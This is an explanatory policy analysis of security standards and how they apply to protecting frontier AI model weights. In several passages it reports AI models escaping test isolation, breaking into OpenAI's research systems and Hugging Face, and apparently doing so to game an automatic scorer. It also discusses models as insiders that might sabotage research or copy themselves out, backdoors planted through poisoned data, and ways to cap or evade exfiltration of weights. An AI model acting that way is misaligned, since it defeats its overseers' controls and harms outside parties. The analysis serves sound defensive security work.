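Regulators also learn from failures, and sometimes change from one kind of rule to another. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, first ordered operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and look for weaknesses. In July, it added a second directive listing specific measures.

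TSA could move this fast because a law allows it to issue urgent directives without public comment, according to its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*. Many operators told the agency afterwards that the requirements were unworkable in their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022). The equipment that controls pumps and valves is harder to update than office computers, since an operator may have to stop the flow of fuel to do it. Companies' requests for workarounds or extra time overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity staff, SecurityWeek reports, citing Politico. The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines* (2022) reports that lawmakers and outside experts also criticised the directive.

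A year after issuing the list, the agency replaced it with a directive that it said would focus on performance-based measures instead of prescriptive ones (TSA, 2022). Each operator now writes its own implementation plan. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary from a company that sells security for industrial equipment, the plan must cover how the operator identifies its critical systems, separates its networks, controls access and monitors for intruders, among other things.

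TSA's directive is only loosely "performance-based". An outcome-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense would require that no attack stop the fuel supply. TSA instead names families of controls and lets the operator fill in the details, so its directive is closer to a management-based rule with set topics. The directive is still demanding, because each operator must send TSA a plan every year for assessing its own defences, and TSA must approve it. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports the agency's estimate that 100 operators will spend 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, or about 800 hours each.

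TSA has kept the new approach through several renewals. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule based on that approach, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The rule was still a proposal in June 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) was published.

No public figures show whether pipelines became harder to attack, and every critical operator changed regime at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The operators' objections do not show whether the list worked, since companies would also complain about one that was expensive and effective. The large number of requests is better evidence, and suggests that a list written in two months, without consultation, did not fit a large share of the companies it covered. A regulator of frontier developers would have far fewer companies to consult, and could visit all of them before publishing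 anything.

### Defence suppliers: from a promise to an inspection

From the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts required suppliers that held sensitive but unclassified information to implement SP 800-171, NIST's control list for such suppliers. The suppliers reported their own compliance. In July 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of a sample of contractors, which found that they did not consistently implement the required controls. The failures included missing multi-factor authentication and weak passwords.

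In late 2020, the department began asking suppliers to calculate a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing requirement, so the lowest possible score is −203. These scores can be very unreliable. The contractor MORSECORP reported 104 points, but a consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, with only 22% of the controls in place. MORSECORP left the old score on file for almost another year, and in March 2025 it settled a Justice Department case for $4.6 million. The case came to light through a legal claim, so it is likely to be much worse than average.

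The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The first version, published in January 2020, had five levels and required an outside assessment at every one. A supplier had to meet every requirement of its level before it could win a contract. Small companies in particular objected to the cost. In November 2021, the department cut the scheme to three levels and let companies at the lowest level assess themselves again.

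Most companies at the second level, which uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, need a certificate from an independent assessor every three years. The third level adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172, the supplement aimed at advanced persistent threats, and government staff carry out the assessment. Under the revised scheme, a company with at least 88 of the 110 points can receive a conditional certificate if it has all the most important controls in place, and it then has 180 days to complete the rest.

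The roll-out has been slow. The rule that created the current programme took effect in December 2024, and the rule that put it into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025. For the first year after that, most suppliers only had to assess themselves. Under the rule's timetable, outside certification became a general condition for new second-level contracts on 10 November 2026, and the last phase begins two years later. The department estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need the second-level certificate. Assessors will use the second revision of SP 800-171, although the third is now current.

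It is too early to know how outside certification has affected security, and the department may struggle to find out. In December 2021, GAO criticised it for not having measures of outcomes, such as a lower risk to sensitive information. The department can count certificates to see how many suppliers have the controls, but that count will not measure how much less information foreign states steal.

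### Card payments: a second route to compliance

PCI DSS has always had to fit businesses as different as a corner shop and an airline. For years, a business that could not meet a requirement for a legitimate technical or business reason could use a compensating control, a substitute that needed its assessor's approval. This option did not help a business that could meet the requirement but had a better method, and new technology made such cases more common.

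Version 4.0, which the PCI council published in March 2022, added a customised approach. Nearly every requirement now comes with a statement of its purpose, and a business may use its own control instead of the prescribed method if it can show that the control achieves that purpose. The business must describe the control, analyse the risk, test the control and keep the evidence. Its assessor then designs a separate test. An assessor who helped design the control may not assess it.

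The council intended this route for large firms with experienced security teams, and businesses that only fill in a self-assessment questionnaire cannot use it. A few requirements remain fixed for everyone. For example, no business may use this route to justify keeping a card's security code after a payment has gone through.

The old version expired in March 2024, and the last of the new requirements became compulsory a year later. Outsiders cannot compare the two routes because public breach reports do not normally state which one the victim took. There is some reason to worry about the customised route. Paid services certified Rahaman and colleagues' faulty shop even though they were checking it against fixed rules, and an assessor who also has to design the test has more room to please a client.

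### Exceptions, inspections and a counterexample

The three histories suggest that lists acquire exceptions and that regulators who give companies more freedom ask for more proof in return. TSA dropped its list but insisted on approving companies' plans. The PCI council let firms replace its methods but made them document and test the replacements. The Pentagon's case fits less neatly, since SP 800-171 was a list from the start but had no inspector. The department added one, and then allowed exceptions. The Cyber Safety Review Board's advice after the Microsoft breach also combined flexibility with checks. The board named eight technical protections that cloud providers should adopt, allowed equivalents, and asked a government agency to check every year which providers had them and publish the results.

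Regulators add exceptions in response to complaints, which reach them at once. They add inspections after someone discovers that companies were not doing what they said, which can take years. TSA replaced its list after 12 months, while the Pentagon took almost nine years to get from its deadline for SP 800-171 to a general requirement for outside certificates. If a control list for AI developers followed the same course, companies would win exceptions long before anyone found out whether the list was working.

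A standard for the American power grid moved in the opposite direction, from a flexible rule towards a fixed one. After gunmen fired on a substation in California in 2013, regulators required owners of transmission lines to assess which of their sites were critical, have an outsider verify the assessment, and write plans to protect those sites. In September 2026, the federal energy regulator approved a new version with a fixed proximity rule of 1,500 feet, according to *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026), an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Owners have until October 2028 to comply. Verification had not removed the need for a fixed number, because an outsider can confirm that each company followed its own method while companies with different methods still reach different answers about the same kind of site.

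Cyber Essentials, a British scheme, is another exception to the pattern. It has kept its five controls since 2014 without offering a customised route, probably because most firms join by choice and a company that finds a control unworkable can stay out. Pipeline operators did not have that option, and developers under a mandatory list would not either. Those developers would ask for exceptions, and because there are only a handful of them, a single exception could leave a large share of the world's most capable models outside the rule.

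## The security record of AI developers

No law in force requires frontier developers to adopt particular controls, so their current security mostly reflects their own choices. The companies supply nearly all the public information about their security. Outsiders have audited some of their systems and scored their published policies, and a series of incidents in 2026 gave a rare view of how the controls work in practice.

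### Certificates for products

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 Type 2 reports. For a Type 2 report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, six of them in scope for both standards. One of the six is the API Platform, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. Two more products, for government customers, have FedRAMP approval.

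According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its ISO 27001 certificate covers the management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. This list contains only products, with no training cluster or store of weights. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes the audited systems as the infrastructure that supports the API and the business versions of ChatGPT.

Anthropic similarly presents its certificates as credentials for its commercial products. It also holds a certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, which is listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, describes the environment covered by the SOC 2 report as the one where Anthropic's models process customers' requests (*TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, 2026).

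These audits probably cover some copies of the weights, because the servers that run a model for customers must hold its weights. But a developer also keeps weights on the clusters where it trains new models and saves checkpoints, and no public information shows that the audits cover those. Customers can ask both companies for the full documents, which may define a wider scope.

Microsoft's certificate, issued by the auditor Schellman, is broader. It covers the management system behind the Azure cloud and Microsoft's other online services, including their development and infrastructure. A developer that trains on Azure therefore rents infrastructure covered by the certificate, but it still decides which of its own staff and programs can access the model weights.

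Customers want these certificates because they worry about their own data, so it makes sense for a developer to certify the systems that hold it. But the certificates provide little evidence of how well the developer protects its models from theft.

### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic has published an unusual amount about how it protects model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also had an early version of the bandwidth limit that the SL5 draft calls for. It hoped the limit would eventually make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, but did not claim to have achieved this.

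Anthropic had published its plans for these controls the previous October. The plans included fake weight files to catch intruders and a council of executives to oversee security using a risk-based approach in line with ISO 27001. Anthropic has therefore combined the two kinds of standard by writing its own control list and using its own risk assessment to determine which attackers the list should stop.

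Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use familiar methods against many targets at once. It did not cover a state agency that singled out Anthropic and devised a new attack. In the month the standard came into use, a change to a footnote widened the exclusion for insiders, according to Anthropic (2026). The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

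Anthropic called the change minor, but the standard no longer covered an employee whom a foreign agency had bribed or blackmailed, even an unsophisticated one. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, but says it cannot guarantee results against attackers who continually adapt. It makes separate recommendations for the whole industry as models improve. For example, it thinks a developer whose model can automate the work of large teams of top researchers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4.

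Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 at that point. It argues that if a careful developer pauses to improve its protections while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may be less safe. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to reduce risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It may now accept a level of remaining risk that it says the industry as a whole should not accept. The AI governance research organisation GovAI, in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, prefers this honesty to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

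In a separate public roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027, though it says its goals are open to change. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate much top-level research as soon as early 2027, several months before that deadline. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, although the SL5 draft depends on such a network.

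### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, with their reasons and any supporting quotations.

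Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so unsolved technical problems cannot fully explain the low scores.

The score for treating risks covers both protection against model theft and safeguards against misuse. The median score was 21%, and a company that copied the best practice throughout would have scored 54%. The researchers found a more basic weakness in how companies define the risk they will tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. ISO 27001 requires an organisation to define what risk it will accept before it assesses any risks.

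The scores measure what companies promise in their written policies, so a company with excellent security and a short policy would score poorly. Stelling and colleagues state that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark came partly from SaferAI's own earlier work, and the scores predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

Even so, the study found that many of the promises in the 12 policies apply only "as appropriate" or cover things the company "may consider", which leaves the American state laws little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way to hold companies to account.

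### Where developers stood in 2025

Developers do not publish their position on RAND's scale, so outsiders rely on informed guesses. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated in a talk on 30 May 2025 that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some work on SL4, while others were much further behind. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops.

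Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and knows security staff at several developers, but she called this her own estimate and gave no evidence that others could check. The estimate is also 18 months old. Anthropic's policies are reasonably consistent with it. ASL-3 was meant to protect against attackers at around the SL3 level, and in July 2026 the company still recommended SL4 for the future without committing to it. If the estimate was right, most developers in 2025 could not have been expected to stop a state agency making a serious effort.

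### An intruder, an engineer and some contractors

The New York Times first reported in July 2024 that someone had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The company told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. It believed that the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen.

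Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded an AI company in China. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

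In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft. On 20 August, a federal judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage, finding too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four Chinese investment entities.

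An unsophisticated theft thus went on for almost a year at a company with a strong reputation for security. Ding took documents, which are tiny compared with a set of weights, so a limit on bandwidth would not have stopped him. The verdict also shows a practical problem with Anthropic's exclusion of state-compromised insiders. After an investigation and a full trial, a court could not establish that Ding was working for a state, and a security team has no better way to identify such insiders in advance.

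In another case, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few people at contracted data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used its models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also found that its bioweapon filters had not been running on the contractors' platforms.

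### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious known security incident at an AI developer began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Without a human directing the attack, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

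The main intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the cause. By then the models had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

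OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had noticed models communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how important this was. OpenAI also had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, far more access than outsiders usually get, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They concluded that the models were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring system, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how that system worked. The analysis left OpenAI as the main source for the early warnings in May and June and for the company's response after 13 July.

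The incident also shows how little OpenAI's certificates cover. The audit period for its latest SOC 2 report ended on 30 June 2026, and models were already getting around restrictions on its research systems before then. OpenAI says the later events did not affect customers' data or its products, so the auditor's findings about those products may have been correct.

### Would ordinary good practice have prevented it?

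The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) that long-established practices such as stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented the incident or made it less serious. If the EFF is right, a short list of basic controls would improve security a good deal at frontier developers, as it does at ordinary companies.

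OpenAI's findings support them on monitoring. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its tools, so the system it had in July might have done worse. But OpenAI's main failure was not using its monitoring where it was needed. A control list could fix this by requiring developers to monitor internal tests as well as products.

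The evidence on isolation is less favourable to a basic list of controls. OpenAI had an isolated test environment and says it had checked that it worked, but the models escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. An inspector with a checklist would probably have found the required control in place. A stricter rule that no single failure could open a route to the internet might have helped, and OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its riskier workloads.

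Anthropic's incidents that summer are a clearer example of a basic failure. In three cases, its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because an outside supplier had misconfigured the test environment. The models were not supposed to have internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Checking the connection before the test could have caught the mistake.

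Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) said that frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices" and listed familiar controls such as penetration testing, access restrictions and continuous monitoring. He also acknowledged that AI agents can fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security was never designed to handle. The incident a month later involved both familiar security problems and unpredictable agent failures.

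It also changed OpenAI's position on regulation. The company had lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law by making developers monitor models during training and testing and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI said its own improvements had come at "great cost", and a chief executive quoted in the article pointed out that smaller competitors might not be able to afford them. OpenAI would gain from a rule that made rivals pay for controls it had already bought, but that does not make the controls less useful.

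### No confirmed theft of weights

None of these incidents is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, identified no confirmed theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND mentions reportedly began with people the companies had given copies to.

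The lack of any public report of a stolen frontier model is weak evidence of good security, because a theft could easily remain secret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a thief has already copied a frontier model. If the public would hear of such a theft nine times out of ten, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the public would hear of it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

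The known incidents suggest that the second figure is closer. OpenAI's models attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed, even though the models made no great effort to hide from its security staff. Anthropic learned about its contractors only when an outsider told it. OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 intrusion to the public, and the state laws still do not require a developer to report stolen weights unless someone is killed or injured. A government that had copied a model would also want to keep its use secret.

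Some rivals may not need to steal the files. Meserole warns that a model trained on a better model's answers can gain that model's abilities without its safeguards.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to make the model's weights more secure and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it acts on human intentions and values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training earlier that year after their models attacked outside systems. Amodei said that no incident prompted the new delay.

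In ISO 27001 terms, Anthropic tightened its criterion for accepting risk, found that its controls fell short, and postponed the activity that would have created the risk. No law required this. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay therefore counts against the view that a developer will always find a reason to accept a risk when safety would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

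But Anthropic chose the new standard, judged that it did not meet it, and set the length of the delay. A competitor facing the same attackers could have judged differently and kept training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It says he also proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their security has improved to match. The delay protects only a model that does not exist yet, not Anthropic's existing weights, which stay where they are while the company works on the improvements.

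## Where the comparison with ordinary corporate IT holds and where it fails

Anthropic delayed a model partly to protect it from theft. Most research on security standards concerns organisations facing other risks, such as ransomware, card fraud and lost customer records. Some of its findings apply directly to frontier developers, but others depend on assumptions about attackers and losses that do not hold for model weights.

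### What carries over

Like any other company, a developer has staff who log in with passwords, software that needs patching and suppliers who make mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which classes of attacker could use each of 44 attack vectors, most of them taken from RAND's study of model weights. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of them, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems, deception of staff, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks need little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. Foreign agencies can use them too, and have no reason to use a secret software flaw when an exposed password would get them in.

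The insurance evidence for hardening and prompt patching also applies to AI developers. So does the evidence about suppliers and insiders, as the cases of Anthropic's contractors and Google's Linwei Ding show. The experts largely agreed on what the two lowest security levels should contain, which is mostly good practice that costs a company little. A developer would struggle to justify leaving out any of it, so there is good support for a short compulsory list at these levels.

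### Attackers who can wait

Basic controls protect an ordinary firm partly by sending criminals to easier targets, but a state that wants a frontier model has only a handful of companies to choose from. RAND's SL4 attacker is a state agency that assigns 100 people to one operation for a year, and RAND estimates that the leading countries can run more than 100 such operations annually. If five of those operations targeted AI companies each year, one against each of five developers, and each had a 20% chance of success, a developer would have about an even chance of losing its weights within three years.

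OpenAI and Anthropic are not ready for skilled hackers working for a government. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts a Financial Times story of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below SL3, a level that should stop criminal groups but not these hackers. That would be some progress since May 2025, when Thiergart thought most developers were just finishing SL2.

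Patient attackers weaken the case for both kinds of standard. They can study a published list and spend a year on whatever it leaves out. A developer that assesses its own risks has to guess the plans of intelligence agencies, and other governments usually have the best information about those plans. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring people from US intelligence to help. Former officials bring experience, but they no longer see the latest classified reports. A government does, so it is better placed than a company to decide which attackers the company must be able to stop.

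### Losses that nobody can undo or estimate

Ordinary standards include many recovery controls, such as backups, which are of little use once model weights have been stolen. A list that mixes prevention with recovery can therefore make a developer look better protected than it is. The permanence of the loss is an even bigger problem for risk-based frameworks, whose main advantage is that companies learn from mistakes and adjust their controls in the next cycle. A developer can still learn from near misses and other companies' incidents, but changes made after its own weights are stolen come too late to protect them. The commercial damage fades as newer models come out, but a stolen model that could help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so years later.

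Most of the harm from a theft would fall on outsiders, so a developer is likely to accept more risk than the public would, as the Gordon-Loeb model predicts. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. A developer that spends heavily on security can also fall behind rivals that don't. These incentives are a reason not to let developers set their own criteria for accepting risk, but they don't count against control lists, or against risk-based frameworks in which a regulator sets the criteria and developers choose the controls.

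Developers also have no history of claims from which to estimate the chance of a theft. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, note that, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, AI has little precedent showing how a company's security lapse could seriously harm society. Five developers over four years provide only 20 company-years of experience. Even if every theft had come to light, a record of no thefts in 20 company-years would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 14% per company, at the usual 95% confidence level.

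A lack of data weakens risk-based frameworks more than it weakens control lists. ISO 27001 requires a company to judge the likelihood of each risk, and nobody can check whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate for the theft of model weights. People who write control lists also need evidence, but for some controls, such as encryption, they can rely on knowing how the control works.

### A handful of firms

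There are so few developers that statistical analysis is almost impossible, but supervising them is much easier. The main complaint about the first pipeline directive was that a single list did not suit such varied operators. A regulator with five or ten companies could visit them all, write a common list and add requirements for each company's buildings and networks. It could also station inspectors permanently at each developer, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does at nuclear power plants.

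Inspectors who know a company well can also judge its risk assessments, so close supervision would improve either kind of standard. It helps lists more because it removes the main reason for preferring flexibility. But inspectors who work beside the same people for years may become too sympathetic to them.

### Models as insiders

Security standards for ordinary companies are designed for human insiders. A company can check their backgrounds, watch for sudden wealth and take away their passes when they leave. But some of the insiders at an AI developer are models, which write code, run experiments and have access to internal systems. During the OpenAI incident in July 2026, models gained administrator access to a research cluster without any human directing the attack. The incident led to calls for new regulation and different ways of testing frontier models, according to *Researchers and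 policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

A model can cause a leak without bad intentions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access could reveal restricted research to an unauthorized employee. An outsider could also corrupt a model's training data so that a trigger later causes the model to collect or send out secrets.

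Some familiar controls provide less protection when models carry them out. Suppose two people must approve any access to the weights, and each wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of bad requests. If a developer replaces them with two copies of a model that has the same error rate, and the copies always make the same mistakes, both will approve 10%. The developer would still satisfy a rule that required two approvals, unless the rule also required the approvers to be independent.

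Thiergart and colleagues treat models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a distinct insider threat. They expect defences against states to help considerably against such models, but the first draft of their SL5 standard contains no measures specifically for misaligned models. If the most demanding list lacks these measures, a list borrowed from ordinary IT will lack them too. A risk-based framework can at least require a developer to consider the problem before anyone has written a standard control for it. But the developer would then be judging its own product and may trust it too readily.

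### Attack methods that change within months

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In September, the head of China's Ministry of State Security named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He thought such models could help people find software flaws and develop malware faster, but did not accuse anyone of using either against China. His ministry oversees Chinese intelligence, so at least one powerful agency is paying close attention to what these models can do.

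Frontier developers are targets of AI-assisted attacks and also make the tools used in them. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme.

Better tools also affect RAND's scale, which defines attackers by their number, time and budget. A criminal group with ten experts and $1 million can do more with a 2026 model than it could in 2024. Controls that were enough for SL3 when RAND published the scale may therefore no longer be enough, even though the definition of SL3 has not changed.

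Standards change much more slowly. The payment card industry allowed three years between publishing version 4.0 of its list and enforcing the last of the new requirements. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers because defenders often have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and coordinate with others before using it.

Rapid change is a strong argument against lists that name specific defences. Risk-based frameworks are easier to update because a company can add a control without waiting for a standards body, but a yearly risk assessment may also be out of date within months. A list would last longer if it set response deadlines, such as a number of days to fix a flaw that attackers have begun to use.

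### Controls that depend on what the weights are like

Most controls block a known route of attack. Patching closes software flaws, login checks make stolen passwords less useful, and staff vetting makes it harder for a spy to get hired. Other controls depend on properties of the thing they protect, so they can work even if the attacker uses a route nobody has thought of.

Several properties of model weights make them easier to protect. They are very large, whereas the signing key stolen from Microsoft was tiny. Customers need a model's answers but never the weights themselves, and a developer can keep the weights in a few places.

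A limit on outgoing data relies on the model weights being large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that it might protect the weights even if an attacker completely controlled the servers that run the model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than that, "regardless of their attack vector".

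The limit can apply to the total amount of data or to the speed at which it leaves. A thief could copy one terabyte in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The extra time gives the developer more chances to notice the theft. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a 2% chance of detection each day.

| Speed limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time |
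|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 98% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 83% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 15% |

The benefit can be much greater than that of another ordinary control. In the earlier example of a state agency that tries 20 attack vectors in one year out of ten, a list covering 18 of them reduced the yearly risk only from 10% to 9%. Adding a cap that stops four out of five thefts, whichever vector the agency used to get in, would reduce the risk to 1.8% if the weights can leave only over the network.

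A slow connection is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can wait. At 1 megabit a second, a connection can carry almost 4 terabytes in a year. An agency that used a quarter of that capacity for stolen data, disguised as normal work, could copy a one-terabyte model in about a year. A speed limit therefore still depends on somebody noticing the theft. A fixed limit on the total amount of data sent avoids that problem, but the developer has to stop sending legitimate data once it reaches the limit.

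How tight the cap can be depends on the model's use. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabit a second allows roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text each second. That may be enough for a research team, but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by, for example, removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area. Compressing the text also helps. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes an extreme version in which a strong model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model's questions. On three hard tests, this let the weaker model solve between 7% and 38% of the problems that it had failed and the strong model had solved. A cap that tight would protect the weights very well but waste most of the strong model's ability.

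Even an imperfect cap can be useful. Anthropic found that introducing one forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

A cap on outgoing data suits a control list because an inspector can measure the speed or the total. A new attack method does not automatically make the cap obsolete, but a change in the weights might. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress weights enough to reduce the copying time from months to days. If a useful copy takes up a tenth of the space, the cap has to be ten times lower to give the same protection. A law should therefore require developers to recalculate the cap regularly instead of setting it permanently.

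RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how to take this approach further in buildings that only run finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses hardware that lets data through in only one direction. RAND considers the design feasible with proven technology, but its limited connections and fixed software make it unsuitable for most purposes. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. Nevo thought that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the strongest states, and RAND's design avoids that problem by limiting how the model can be used.

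### What a cap leaves open

A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a network cap does not stop someone from carrying that card out of the building. The developer still needs locked equipment, blocked ports, searches and rules against working alone, and each covers only some of the ways to remove a device.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models for this purpose. Five billion tokens of plain text take up about 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and would pass through a connection of 1 megabit a second in less than two days. A cap on outbound traffic that made it impractical to steal the weights would therefore hardly slow this kind of copying.

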